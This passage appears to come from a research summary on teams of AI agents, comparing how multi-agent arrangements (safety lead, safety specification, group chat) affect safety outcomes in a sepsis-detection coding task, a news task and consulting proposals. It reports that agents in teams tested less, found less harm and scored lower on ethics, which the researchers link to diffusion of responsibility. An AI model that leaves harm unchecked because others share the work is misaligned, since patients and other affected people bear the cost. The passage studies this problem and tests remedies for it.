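The researchers tried several remedies. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider safety. Teams did better when the manager either appointed one programmer as *safety lead*, with permission to change any module, or wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work. The table shows the average increase over the ordinary team in the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points. The last column shows the gain that remains after adjusting statistically for whether agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

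| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Most of the single agent's advantage disappears after the adjustment, as does most of the safety lead's. This fits the explanation that teams did worse because they tested and repaired less, but does not prove it. Agents that test more may also be more careful in other ways, and the model that labelled the records had access to each run's outcome.

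The specification, by contrast, hardly changed how often agents tested the program or discovered harm, and its gain barely shrank after the adjustment. The researchers infer that it made programmers more cautious within their own modules. The specification alone helped only modestly, and not with every model. Combining it with a safety lead was the most reliable arrangement. In the news task, the combination brought teams to within a few points of the single agent for every model except Opus 4.6, which stayed 8 points behind.

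Diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap in the news task, where the statistical link was consistent only for Opus 4.7. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, teams with Opus 4.1 received lower ethics scores than a single agent, but teams that also had an independent ethics lead scored higher than the single agent. All the models came from Anthropic. The two goals in the sepsis task conflict, so every gain in safety also meant treating more patients and spending more money.
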